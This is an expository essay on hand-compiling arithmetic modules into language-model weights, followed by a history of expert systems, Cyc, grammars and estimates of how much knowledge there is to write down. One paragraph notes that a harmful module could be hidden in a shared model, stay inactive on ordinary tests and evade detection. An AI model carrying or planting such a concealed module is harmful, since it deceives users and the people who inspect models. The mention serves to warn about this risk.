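A compiled module can also be connected more closely, working alongside the language model in the same layers. In Tracr-Injection, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) cleared room in a model's residual stream for a compiled program. According to Sah, they then used gradient descent to repair the damage to the model's language abilities. Sah wanted to avoid gradient descent altogether but found that clearing room without repairs was very harmful. Removing 48 of 2,560 dimensions disturbed next-token predictions 43 to 69 times as much as Sah's final method, which adds new dimensions and leaves the old ones unchanged.

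Sah tested this method on IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. Suppose someone gives the modified Granite the prompt "475308 + 286915 =".

Granite keeps 2,560 numbers at each position, and Sah adds another 1,140 for the compiled module. No weights connect the old numbers to the new ones, but they still affect each other because most layers begin with a normalisation step that divides the whole list by its root mean square, a measure of the typical size of its entries. Adding 1,140 numbers close to zero lowers the root mean square, so Granite's own numbers would come out about 20% too large. Sah corrects this by multiplying them by √(2560/3700), or about 0.83. Without this correction, Granite's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 77.3% to 57.5%, and Qwen's fell from 93.0% to 38.5%.

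Normalisation also rescales the module's numbers. A layer reading the digit 8 receives 8λ, where λ depends on the other numbers at that position and can vary more than 250-fold. Sah stores a 1 next to the digit as a reference, so the layer receives both λ and 8λ. Dividing the second by the first gives 8 whatever λ is.

Granite's MLP layers have no division operation. They put one scaled input through a fixed curve, SiLU(s) = s/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and multiply the result by another scaled input. Sah obtains division from many such products, using the identity

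(12/π²) ∫ SiLU(−eᵘr)(−eᵘv) du = v/r,

where r is the reference as received, v is the digit as received, and u runs over all real numbers. Substituting t = eᵘr turns the left side into v/r times (12/π²) ∫ t/(eᵗ + 1) dt, with t running from zero to infinity. That last integral equals π²/12, so only v/r remains.

A network can't compute an integral, but it can add up a few dozen units, each with a scale about 1.73 times the previous one. If λ changes, the same pattern of activity shifts along these units and its total barely changes. The gaps between the scales cause an error of less than seven parts in a million. When Sah used a single scale instead, Granite got only 8.3% of sums right.

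Granite splits the two numbers into the tokens 475, 308, 286 and 915, and the module needs all four at the equals sign. Attention heads fetch each token from a particular distance back. In Granite, attention scores depend on distance through a sum of cosines with different frequencies. Sah chose the weights in this sum so that it is 1 at the intended distance and at most −0.355 at every other distance up to 1,024 tokens. If there is no number at the intended distance, the head reads a zero. Qwen splits numbers into single digits, and most of its layers don't use ordinary attention, so its module moves digits along by one to three tokens at a time.

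The first 11 layers of the Granite module also check that the text is a sum it can handle. If they find a currency sign, a decimal point or a chain of several operations, the module adds nothing to the output.

**Adding.** The next 19 layers do the arithmetic. The module carries a 1 whenever a column's total is above 9.5.

| Column | Total, including any carry | Carry? | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|
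| Ones | 8 + 5 = 13 | yes | 3 |
| Tens | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | no | 2 |
| Hundreds | 3 + 9 = 12 | yes | 2 |
| Thousands | 5 + 6 + 1 = 12 | yes | 2 |
| Ten thousands | 7 + 8 + 1 = 16 | yes | 6 |
| Hundred thousands | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | no | 7 |

Each comparison with a threshold takes two layers, because a single layer of this type can't make the comparison reliably for every λ, as Sah proves. Rounding can still cause a wrong carry. In the 16-bit format, Granite's module once gave −348 × 29 as −9082 instead of −10092. Running the module's small set of weights in a 32-bit format fixed this and every other rounding error that Sah traced.

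The last ten layers add a large amount to the score of the token 762, and next to the score of the token 223. The module then adds exactly zero, and Granite continues the sentence after 762223.

This last step is sensitive to how digits are grouped. An earlier version of the module gave Granite its answers one digit at a time. On 60 school word problems from the benchmark GSM8K, Granite's score fell from 68.33% to 36.67%, even though the module had calculated correctly in 18 of the 19 problems that Granite newly got wrong. Granite's input rarely contains numbers split into single digits, so it interpreted "6" followed by "4" as 6.4. Unmodified Granite made the same kind of mistake when Sah gave it numbers split this way. Grouping the digits as Granite normally does raised the score to 70%.

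### What the module improved, and what it cost

Sah tested the modules on 1,200 additions, subtractions and multiplications with positive and negative numbers of up to six digits. The digits they produced were correct in 99.17% of cases on Granite and 100% on Qwen. The modules' nonzero weights amounted to at most 0.057% of the model's size. The same two models scored 42.2% and 61.7% after fine-tuning (further training) on 12,800 examples.

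That comparison mixes two measures, because the higher figures count only the digits that came from the module, whereas a user sees the whole answer. A more direct comparison gives these results:

| Version | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 24.7% | 73.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 42.2% | 61.7% |
| With the compiled module | 96.7% | 99.7% |

The compiled module still does much better than fine-tuning. But fine-tuning made Qwen worse at the task it was meant to teach, so this was a weak training run, and a better one might have come much closer. The module's improvement over the unmodified models is more informative.

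Most of Qwen's remaining mistakes occurred when the module handed control back to Qwen. Sah examined seven wrong answers and found that the module had been right every time. For 10 + −8, the module produced 2, but Qwen then appended a 0, making 20. This was rare when the sum was part of an ordinary sentence, because the surrounding words made a full stop or a new word the likely continuation.

The models' language abilities hardly changed. Across 4,392 questions on mathematics, science, logic and long medical texts, Granite went from 56.47% to 56.92% and Qwen from 66.14% to 66.37%. But when Sah had each model continue 80 passages before and after the change, only half of Granite's continuations and 77.5% of Qwen's were identical. Although the modules did not affect the scores of the words in those passages, small rounding differences can change which of two closely scored words a model picks,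 and the texts differ from that point on.

The scores on word problems give the hybrid position less support. With almost perfect arithmetic available, Granite improved on the full GSM8K test only from 73.16% to 74.15%, and Qwen from 75.59% to 76.35%. The module skips some sums, such as those with dollar signs, and the models could already do many of the others. The remaining errors probably have more to do with understanding the problem and choosing what to calculate, which the module leaves to the language model.

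The module also slows the model down when there is nothing to calculate. Even in Sah's efficient version, which skips the empty connections, processing a 2,048-token text took 36% longer on Granite and 49% longer on Qwen.

Sah also points out a security risk. The modules stayed completely inactive on 11,134 prompts that they weren't meant to answer. Users want this from a calculator, but somebody could hide a harmful module in a publicly shared model in the same way, and ordinary tests would be unlikely to find it. Inspecting the weights might reveal it, because a block of numbers with no connections to the rest of the model is conspicuous.

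### Why not use a calculator?

Instead of using a compiled module, a language model can call an outside program. Sah tested this on the same 1,200 problems with a program that detects sums and passes them to Python. It got every answer right, needed no extra weights, and left the language model unchanged. Sah accepts that this is the straightforward choice wherever the system can pause to run outside code.

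Supporters of compiled modules have three main replies.

Proponents say that a compiled module is faster than an external tool, but the available measurements don't show this. Tzamos's speed-up is relative to ordinary attention. At five tokens per instruction, 30,000 tokens a second comes to 6,000 instructions a second, whereas a laptop processor handles billions. Weng and colleagues found that their modules added only 1–3% to the running time, but they compared the model with the same model without modules, not with one that calls a tool. Chawla and Dhiman didn't compare LM² with a separate story generator. They acknowledge that a separate generator could also run locally, would be easier to update, and might need fewer resources.

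Weng and colleagues did compare accuracy with that of a tool. They gave three language models word problems with large numbers and let them use either compiled modules or PAL, a method in which the model writes Python code. The average scores were:

| Problems | PAL | Compiled modules |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 20.8% | 21.2% |
| Subtraction only | 14.1% | 15.6% |
| Both | 14.8% | 22.2% |

The largest gap is on the mixed problems. Every score there is a multiple of one eighteenth, so the test probably had 18 problems, and the gap amounts to four more correct answers across three models. The models were also from 2023 or earlier and not particularly good at writing code, which puts PAL at a disadvantage. Today's models write code far better, so the result is weak evidence against tools now, but better evidence that modules can help a model that can't write code at all.

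Another reply is that a module is differentiable. Weng and colleagues argue that gradient descent can trace errors back through it, which it can't do through a call to Python, and that the surrounding model could therefore learn to use it. They don't test this advantage against tools. Exactness also works against it. The threshold units in LM² output 0 or 1, and a small change in the input usually leaves the output the same, so there is often no gradient to follow. Chawla and Dhiman had to use an approximate substitute for the gradient to train their generator in the first place. (What further training does to weights that somebody wrote by hand is a separate problem.)

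The last reply, which has stronger evidence, is that a module can work without calling an outside program. Sah's modified models calculated a result in the middle of a sentence and continued properly in 98% of 50 tests on Granite and 100% on Qwen. Everything was in the weights, so the models could run on a secure machine that doesn't allow outside code. A server answering many users at once wouldn't have to pause one conversation to wait for Python, though Sah didn't measure how much time that saves. Tzamos adds that every step appears in the model's output, while a tool returns only an answer. That advantage seems smaller, since a programmer can have a tool log its steps too.

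Putting the calculator in the weights removes the connection to an outside program, but the learned part of the model still has to detect when to calculate and use the result correctly. Hand-offs of this kind can go wrong, as when Granite misread correct digits, Qwen added a zero to a correct answer, and the router for LM² sent a factual question to a story generator.

Most users who want correct sums are currently better off with an ordinary tool. Compiled modules make more sense where outside code is forbidden, where the model can't write code, or where researchers want to know exactly how part of a network works.

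### The tasks people have compiled

The modules on the list are all exact algorithms, and most of them do arithmetic. Sah's compiler can also produce versions for four- and eight-digit numbers, and it passed all 1,728 tests of short logical formulas such as "NOT True OR False AND True". A separate design for dividing six-digit numbers gave the right answer in all 10,000 simulated cases at 32-bit precision. Weng and colleagues contributed the string operations, and the Qwenputer family includes processors and a file system.

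The story generator in LM² is only an apparent exception. Writing even a poor children's story requires some knowledge of words and how they fit together, and the generator got that knowledge from training. Chawla and Dhiman trained it on 50 million characters of stories for 73 minutes and then compiled the result. Compilation can therefore usefully move learned knowledge from one network to another, but it doesn't make that knowledge any easier to read or to write by hand.

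Weng and colleagues are more ambitious, suggesting that tens of thousands of modules could, in theory, give a language model "a comprehensive understanding of concepts". Their experiments show that unrelated modules rarely interfere with one another, so adding more may be feasible. Finding a correct rule for each module remains the harder part. Language models can now write some of those rules, but so far they have done so for tasks like reversing a string, where a few examples are enough to tell a correct program from an incorrect one.

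## The case for writing the knowledge down, and the record of expert systems

Supporters of compiled modules leave common sense to training, but earlier researchers thought people could write that down too. They built expert systems, programs that reason with rules taken from human specialists. One of them, Douglas Lenat, then spent almost forty years extending the method to things everybody knows. None of these systems had its rules put into the weights of a neural network, but they matter here because a compiler needs a finished program, and their builders tried harder than anyone else to write one for knowledge-heavy tasks.

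### Knowledge before inference

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, took his main idea from Dendral, a program that he and his colleagues began in 1965. Dendral works out the structure of a molecule from its formula and some laboratory measurements. The formula C₂₀H₄₃N, for example, fits tens of millions of arrangements of atoms. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, show how many candidates remained as Dendral used more knowledge:

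| Knowledge added | Structures remaining |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading magnetic resonance data | 1 |

Dendral's builders asked chemists how they avoided the search and wrote down the answers, rather than waiting for a computer 43 million times faster.

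Feigenbaum concluded that a program's performance on a difficult task depends mainly on its specific knowledge, and much less on how cleverly it reasons. Lenat and Feigenbaum call this the Knowledge Principle. Their examples include Mycin, a medical expert system from the 1970s that simply worked backwards through every relevant rule. They estimated that 50 to 1,000 if–then rules are enough for competence at many useful tasks, and that adding about as many again brings a program most of the way to expert level.

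Lenat and Feigenbaum's method also partly answers Polanyi. They accept that specialists don't have a ready list of rules, so nobody can write the program in one go. But a specialist who can't state a rule in advance can often say what is wrong with a particular answer. Each correction becomes a new rule, and most of the program accumulates this way.

Explicit rules also have uses that ordinary code lacks. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) give the example of a payroll program, which contains plenty of knowledge about tax but can normally use it only to work out pay. If the same knowledge were written as explicit rules, someone could also ask the program how two more deductions would change their tax.

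### A plan for common sense

Expert systems failed badly outside their specialities. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagine a program for diagnosing skin diseases that is given a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles. They also describe a program that schedules work in a factory where a hole has accidentally been drilled through a milling machine's base plate. A person would realise that the machine can still handle large parts but small ones might fall through. The program can't adapt, because its programmers never gave it any knowledge about base plates.

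People cope with such surprises by falling back on more general knowledge. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can look for a break, as they would in a water pipe, or turn the device off and on again. Understanding language seems to need the same kind of knowledge. The grammar of "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York" allows either the speaker or the statue to be flying, but readers can tell it was the speaker because they know that statues don't fly and that people travel by aeroplane.

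Lenat and Feigenbaum didn't expect a machine to learn all this from nothing, because a learner that knows very little can't tell which generalisations are worth keeping. Lenat had seen his programs AM and Eurisko make surprising discoveries and then run out of them, which he blamed on how little they knew at the start.

Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore proposed three stages. People would first enter a broad base of common sense by hand. Once the system knew enough to understand ordinary text, it would learn faster by reading. After it had absorbed what humanity knows, it would do research of its own. They thought the first stage would need fewer than a million frames (records that each describe one concept), about 200 person-years of work, $50 million and a decade. Reading might take another decade.

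They had little patience with researchers who hoped for a shortcut, and listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among those hopes. They considered the evidence for the Knowledge Principle overwhelming, but the evidence that anyone could complete the plan by 2000 only "suggestive".

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, replied to a later version of the paper in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He objected that Lenat and Feigenbaum went straight from broad intuitions about intelligence to detailed plans for building a system, without a theory of what it means to represent or know something. He also thought that a statement's meaning depends on who uses it and in what situation, so a store of explicit statements leaves out part of what people know. A paper encyclopaedia is useful because its readers supply that part.

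Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that AI was too young for such theories and that researchers would learn more by building a large system and seeing what went wrong. By 1987, Lenat had been building one, Cyc, for three years. Meanwhile, industry was gaining several years of experience with a large set of rules in a narrower expert system.

### XCON and the cost of change

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers to order. A typical system had about 90 components, including cabinets, cables and devices, and many rules governed which of them could go together. DEC tried and failed to write a conventional program to configure the orders. It then turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote an expert system called R1, later XCON.

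XCON starts from the customer's requirements and keeps a description of the partly configured machine. Each rule gives an action and the conditions for taking it, such as adding a cabinet when the remaining devices don't fit in the existing ones. When the description meets a rule's conditions, XCON carries out the action, which changes the description and may allow other rules to apply. XCON repeats this until the configuration is complete.

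Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, and was estimated to save DEC $25 million a year. Other estimates put the saving at $40 million.

XCON was hard to keep up to date. It had fewer than a thousand rules in 1980. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that it had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC had designed a new rule language, RIME, to rewrite it in.

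These figures reflect two problems. DEC kept changing its products, so any description of them would have needed constant revision, whether in rules, ordinary code or training data. But each change also became harder to make, which suggests a problem with the rules themselves. A new rule can alter the situation that any rule that runs after it responds to, and 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs. Very few of those pairs interfere, but the engineer making the change has to know which ones do.

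XCON shows that people can write thousands of useful rules for a commercial task that conventional programmers had failed to automate. It doesn't show much about language or vision, because DEC designed the computer components and could say exactly which combinations were valid.

### How Cyc represents what everyone knows

Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas and later moved it to his own company, Cycorp. His team soon found that entering the facts in encyclopaedias was less useful than entering what encyclopaedia writers assumed readers already knew. For example, if an article says that smelters use up coke to turn ore into metal, a reader can infer that the metal is worth more than the coke or the ore.

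*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cycorp's staff find such assumptions. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse. If "head" is changed to "roof", "its" refers to the barn. The staff therefore need to record that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but no heads. They then look for the most general version that is still normally true, such as "animals have heads".

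Each assertion is a sentence in a formal language called CycL. "People love their children" comes out roughly as

∀x ∀y (person(x) ∧ parent(x, y) → loves(x, y)),

or "for any x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y". Suppose someone asks whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc can combine that assertion with several others:

1. A daughter is a child, so the person loves her.
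2. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and the person has seen it.
3. People are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant.
4. Happy people smile.

To find this chain, Cyc assumes that the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. It can then show the user every step. The answer is very likely but not certain, because each assertion is true by default and may have exceptions. When arguments conflict, Cyc generally gives more weight to the more specific one. For example, a rule about how people in Fred's city speak at home outweighs a rule about his country.

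Some assertions hold only in certain circumstances, so Cyc groups them into contexts called microtheories. A query for Jedi can return several in the *Star Wars* microtheory but none in the one for the real world. Microtheories also save writing, since the assertions in a microtheory about 2023 don't each have to mention the year. A microtheory can inherit assertions from broader ones, as the one for Canadian professional hockey does from those for hockey and for Canadian sport. Cyc has about 10,000 named microtheories. They partly answer Smith's point about situations, although people still have to decide which situations to distinguish.

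General rules can greatly reduce the number of assertions that people have to write. Cycorp would have needed something like a hundred million assertions to record that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, it gave Cyc the standard biological classification and one rule that two groups don't overlap unless one is part of the other.

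Drawing conclusions was harder than Lenat and Feigenbaum's 1987 paper had suggested. It proposed that intelligent behaviour needs no sophisticated new control structure, because a standard procedure could apply whatever the system knows. Cyc's general-purpose reasoner was far too slow for that. Lenat noticed that more than a million consecutive queries had reached it as a last resort and timed out, and around 2013 his team switched it off. Cyc relies on over 1,100 specialised reasoners, one of which only solves quadratic equations. People had to write these methods as well as the facts, though Lenat could reply that knowing how to solve quadratics is knowledge too.

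### Whether Cyc began to learn by itself

The main test of Lenat's plan was whether Cyc would start to learn by reading. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a history of the project by Yuxi Liu, which gives Cyc's size as about 30 million assertions. The outcome differed from the forecast.

| | Forecast in 1987 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 200 person-years | 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | $50 million | $200 million |
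| Entry by hand | about 10 years | still continuing after almost 40 |
| Learning by reading | in the following decade | people still checked every new axiom in 2023 |

Lenat kept revising his timeline for Cyc. In 1990 he expected it to be ready to learn for itself by about 1995. In 2001 he thought volunteers on the internet would help bring it to 100 million assertions by 2007. In 2016 he described it as essentially done. According to Liu, the breakthrough never came and the project failed.

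Cyc might still succeed late, but its size makes that harder to argue. The 1987 forecast was for a million frames, and Lenat and Feigenbaum expected reading to take over from hand entry once 20–50% of those were written. One frame can hold many assertions. If it holds about thirty, Cyc's 30 million assertions would fill all million frames, so Cyc had probably passed the point at which they expected reading to take over.

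Cyc had paying customers. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic, which wanted help with preventing terrorism, detecting insider trading and streamlining databases. Staff at the clinic typed questions about heart patients in restricted English and confirmed what each part meant, and Cyc then turned the questions into database queries. Lenat said the project needed 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer questions were already in its knowledge base. If he was right, Cyc's general knowledge carried over to a specialist task.

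Outsiders have had little chance to check what Cyc can do. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who both favour symbolic methods, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's closed nature may explain why it had so little influence on other researchers. Cyc is therefore weak evidence for or against writing knowledge down by hand, because it is hard to confirm its successes or diagnose its failures.

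Cyc's defenders think it achieved something important. PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat* quotes Marcus as saying that Lenat "never completely succeeded" but showed at least part of the way. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment", although he never managed to use it.

Lenat and Marcus also argue that text leaves out much of what people know. Almost nobody writes that people believe cats can breathe, because everyone takes it for granted. In 2023, ChatGPT could tell them that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but not whether he dies during the play. They thought Cyc could supply the missing common sense. Newer language models answer such questions easily, so a system can evidently recover a great deal of unstated knowledge from text.

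By then, the two men also hoped that language models would help Cyc to read. They gave GPT-3 an English question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain day, and told it to translate the question into CycL. The translation looked nearly right, but it had the date touching the object. They still thought it might be a better starting point for Cyc than the English sentence alone. They admitted Cyc's command of language was well behind ChatGPT's.

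In one respect, the success of language models supports Feigenbaum. They work well because they have absorbed an enormous amount of specific knowledge, and their basic procedure stays the same whatever the topic. Lenat was wrong about how to get the knowledge in. He thought learning couldn't begin until people had written a large knowledge base by hand, but language models learned without one.

### Grammars and translation

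The record is more open for language, because linguists have published and tested large hand-written grammars. Dan Flickinger and colleagues at Stanford began the English Resource Grammar in the early 1990s. It contains rules for how English words combine and a dictionary that describes how each word behaves. It can derive a formal statement of a sentence's meaning.

In 2004, Timothy Baldwin, Emily Bender, Flickinger and two colleagues tested the grammar on sentences from the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. The grammar's dictionary covered every word in only 32% of the sentences. The grammar could analyse 57% of those, and 83% of the sentences it analysed had at least one correct analysis, or about 15% of the whole sample. Missing dictionary entries and missing constructions each accounted for around two fifths of the remaining failures.

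Later versions have a larger dictionary and can guess how an unknown word behaves. They find an analysis for roughly 85–95% of sentences in edited text. This large improvement came from the patient work of a small group, and it goes against the idea that hand-written grammars quickly reach a limit.

Under the grammar's rules, an ordinary sentence can have hundreds of analyses. "She saw the man with the telescope" has at least two, depending on who has the telescope. To pick the most likely analysis, the grammar's developers use a statistical model, which they trained on sentences for which people had already chosen the right one.

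Machine translation went through a similar change on a larger scale. Rule-based systems analysed a sentence, replaced its words and rearranged the result to suit the other language. They could be excellent in a narrow field. METEO translated Canadian weather forecasts from English into French for more than two decades from 1977, helped by their small vocabulary and repetitive sentences. The European Commission began using a more general system, Systran, in 1976.

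Open-ended text was much harder. A translator needs to know about ink and sheep to tell whether "pen" means a writing tool or an enclosure, and there are endless choices of this sort. Statistical systems made these choices by learning from existing translations which phrases usually correspond. Google relied on Systran for most languages until 2007, when it switched to its own statistical system. The software company ABBYY spent over $80 million on a system that translated through a hand-built, language-independent representation of meaning. By the early 2010s it had concluded that it couldn't compete with Google, and it put the technology to other uses.

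Like Tesla's switch to trained vision networks, Google's choice is better evidence about value for money than about whether the rules could have improved.

Abstract Wikipedia has revived hand specification to produce encyclopedia articles in many languages. Denny Vrandečić proposed it in 2020, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, adopted it that year. Contributors are meant to write an article's content once, in a language-independent notation, and functions written by volunteers then turn it into text in different languages. If an entry recorded that Marie Curie was a physicist, for example, the French functions would have to choose the feminine *physicienne*. Wikifunctions, the public library for these functions, opened in 2023.

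Abstract Wikipedia avoids the step that Cyc failed at, which is turning ordinary prose into formal statements. That step requires working out what the writer meant, but Abstract Wikipedia's contributors write the formal statements themselves. Turning those statements into acceptable if wooden prose is fairly easy, and Cyc has long done it with templates. Abstract Wikipedia could therefore be very useful in languages with few Wikipedia editors without showing that anyone can specify language understanding by hand.

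### What cheaper labour would and wouldn't fix

Expert systems ran into several different problems, and only some of them came from the cost of people's time.

The most famous problem with expert systems was what engineers called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, the difficulty of turning what people know into explicit rules quickly and accurately enough. Much of the difficulty was the labour required. Cyc's assertions cost about $7 each on average, and the English Resource Grammar's dictionary lacked entries that nobody had yet written. AI models that write rules cheaply could ease the bottleneck a great deal. But Lenat and Marcus report that when Cycorp tried larger teams, total productivity usually fell because the work became less coherent. Adding writers, whether human or AI, helps only if their contributions fit together.

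The same limit applies to interactions between rules. XCON's engineers had trouble because they had to understand how each change would affect existing rules, and adding rules faster would have made that harder. Better organisation can help. DEC designed RIME for this purpose, and Cyc's microtheories keep many assertions apart. But the microtheories themselves became complicated. In a version of Cyc that Cycorp gave to researchers, some were 50 levels deep, and even a trained person could need several minutes to choose the right one for a new assertion. An AI model could check far more combinations than a person, so it might help more with testing rules than with writing them.

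Brittleness is partly a shortage of rules too. Someone can add a rule that cars don't get measles, but the next failure will involve another fact nobody thought to include, and the program gives no warning that the fact is missing. Lenat's remedy was to add general knowledge until the system had something to fall back on. Cyc's developers never published results on a standard test, so nobody outside Cycorp can say how well this worked. Trained systems also fail in unexpected ways, so brittleness alone doesn't show that hand specification is the wrong method.

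The lack of graded judgement looks more fundamental. People can often say which of two readings is more natural, but they can't say that one is 40 times as likely as the other, and a system that weighs many weak clues needs such numbers. Mycin's developers asked doctors for numerical degrees of certainty. Cyc's team tried something similar but had replaced it by 1989 with rules for preferring one argument to another. Those rules work when one argument is clearly more specific, but not when many weak clues conflict.

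Explicit systems can store such numbers. The statistical translation systems kept them in human-readable tables, and the English Resource Grammar works with a model that ranks its analyses. In both cases, the numbers came from examples. A hand-written system could cover much more of language if its developers were allowed to get the numbers by counting or fitting, but it would then no longer be strictly hand-specified.

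## How much knowledge there is to write, and whether it can be shortened

The builders of Cyc and the English Resource Grammar wrote for decades without knowing how much was left to write. A good estimate of the total would help show whether such projects stopped too early or could never have finished. It would also bear on the boldest claim against hand specification, that knowledge-heavy capabilities have no compact program.

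### Description length

The description length of something is the number of bits in the shortest complete statement of it in a given language. A string that repeats "01" half a million times has a million digits, but the Python program that prints it, `print("01"*500000)`, has only 18 characters, or 144 bits. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter.

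The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) explains that switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the length by at most a fixed amount, whatever is being described. That amount is roughly the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. It hardly matters when the interpreter is small, but it matters a great deal when the interpreter contains knowledge. "Decide whether this remark is a joke or an insult" is a complete program of about 50 characters if a large language model runs it, but a fair count has to include the model, which may take up a terabyte.

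Nobody can compute description length in general. Finding a program that does the task proves that the description length is at most that program's length. Proving that nothing shorter exists would mean ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of them will finish running (the halting problem). A compact program that worked could therefore refute the claim that vision or language has none, but supporters of that claim will probably never be able to prove it and can only point to estimates.

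### Turing's billion digits

Turing (1950) gave an early estimate in the paper that proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Estimates of the brain's storage at the time ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing preferred the lower figures and thought that most of this storage held visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ bits, at least against a blind opponent. That is 125 megabytes, half the size he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

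Turing wrote about a thousand bits of program a day, so a billion bits would take one person a million days. He suggested that sixty workers could do it in fifty years, but each would have to work 333 days a year. At a more ordinary 250 days, the job would need eighty workers. He also assumed that "nothing went into the wastepaper basket", but programmers discard some of what they write.

Turing concluded that a faster method was desirable, partly because of his estimate of the labour that programming would take. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would need very little mechanism, and then teaching it. He expected the main drawback of this approach, which is that the teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside the machine.

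Turing's estimate of a billion bits now looks too low, or at least Cyc did not have enough of the right bits. Its 30 million assertions would reach a billion bits at only 33 bits each, but it never came close to conversing like a person.

### What a speaker knows about a language

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, asked how much an adult has learned about how English works. For each part of the language, they estimated how many possibilities a learner starts with and how many remain after learning. Narrowing eight possibilities down to one, for example, takes three bits of information.

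| Part of the language | Low estimate (bits) | Best guess (bits) | High estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Forms of words | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| How common words are | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

The best guesses rest on the simple assumptions that there are about 50 speech sounds, which take 15 bits each, and 40,000 words and idioms, whose forms take 10 bits each. To test how well people know word frequencies, Mollica and Piantadosi asked 251 people to pick the more common of two words. The participants were right 76.6% of the time, about as often as expected if people sorted words into four levels of frequency, which takes 2 bits per word.

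If this total is right, the writing required is modest. At Turing's pace, one person could write 12.5 million bits in a fifty-year career, and his sixty workers could do it in ten months. A child learns about 1,900 bits a day for 18 years, almost twice as fast as Turing wrote.

But word meanings make up 96% of the total, and that figure is the hardest to trust. Mollica and Piantadosi treat a meaning as a position in a space with 300 dimensions and allow one bit for each dimension. Those 300 bits could place "dog" near "wolf" and far from "accordion", but a programmer would have to write separately what the dimensions stand for, how to recognise a dog in a photograph, and why someone might be afraid of one.

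The figure for syntax has a similar problem. It comes from 111 textbook sentences chosen to cover the interesting constructions of English. A three-word sentence has two possible tree structures, so picking the right one takes one bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796, so picking the right one takes about 14 bits. The 111 sentences total 697 bits, less than the information in 90 typed characters. This doesn't contradict the 1,700-page grammar that Halevy and colleagues mention, because the two figures are for different readers. The 697 bits are enough only for a learner who can work out the rest of English from 111 analysed sentences, and nobody has written down how to do that.

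Mollica and Piantadosi also leave out knowledge they had no good way to measure, including tone of voice, how sentences connect, what people mean beyond their literal words, and which words are likely to follow which. Language models train on the last of these, and telling a joke from an insult depends on most of the others. The estimate suggests that the formal part of a language is small enough to write by hand, but it gives no upper limit on the rest.

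### How much a trained model can hold

Researchers can measure how much a network stores by training it on content whose size they know exactly. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. Choosing one of the 67,200 possible birth dates takes 16 bits, and a whole biography takes about 48 bits, excluding the name. They trained language models on sentences stating these facts, then calculated the minimum number of bits each model needed to store to have learned the facts as well as it did. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, or weight, while those trained on each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit.

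*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models can store by training them on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. If each token is one of 1,024 equally likely options, it carries 10 bits. When a trained model gives the right token a probability of ½, only 1 bit of uncertainty is left, so the model must be storing the other 9. As models were trained on more of this data, the stored total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran the same kind of test on a different family of transformers and found about 0.8 bits per weight, so the figure is not the same for all transformers.

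These figures give a rough capacity for a current model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the world's largest open model by number of parameters, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At 2 bits each, they could hold 5.6 trillion bits, or 700 gigabytes. At 0.8 to 3.6 bits each, they could hold between 280 gigabytes and 1.26 terabytes.

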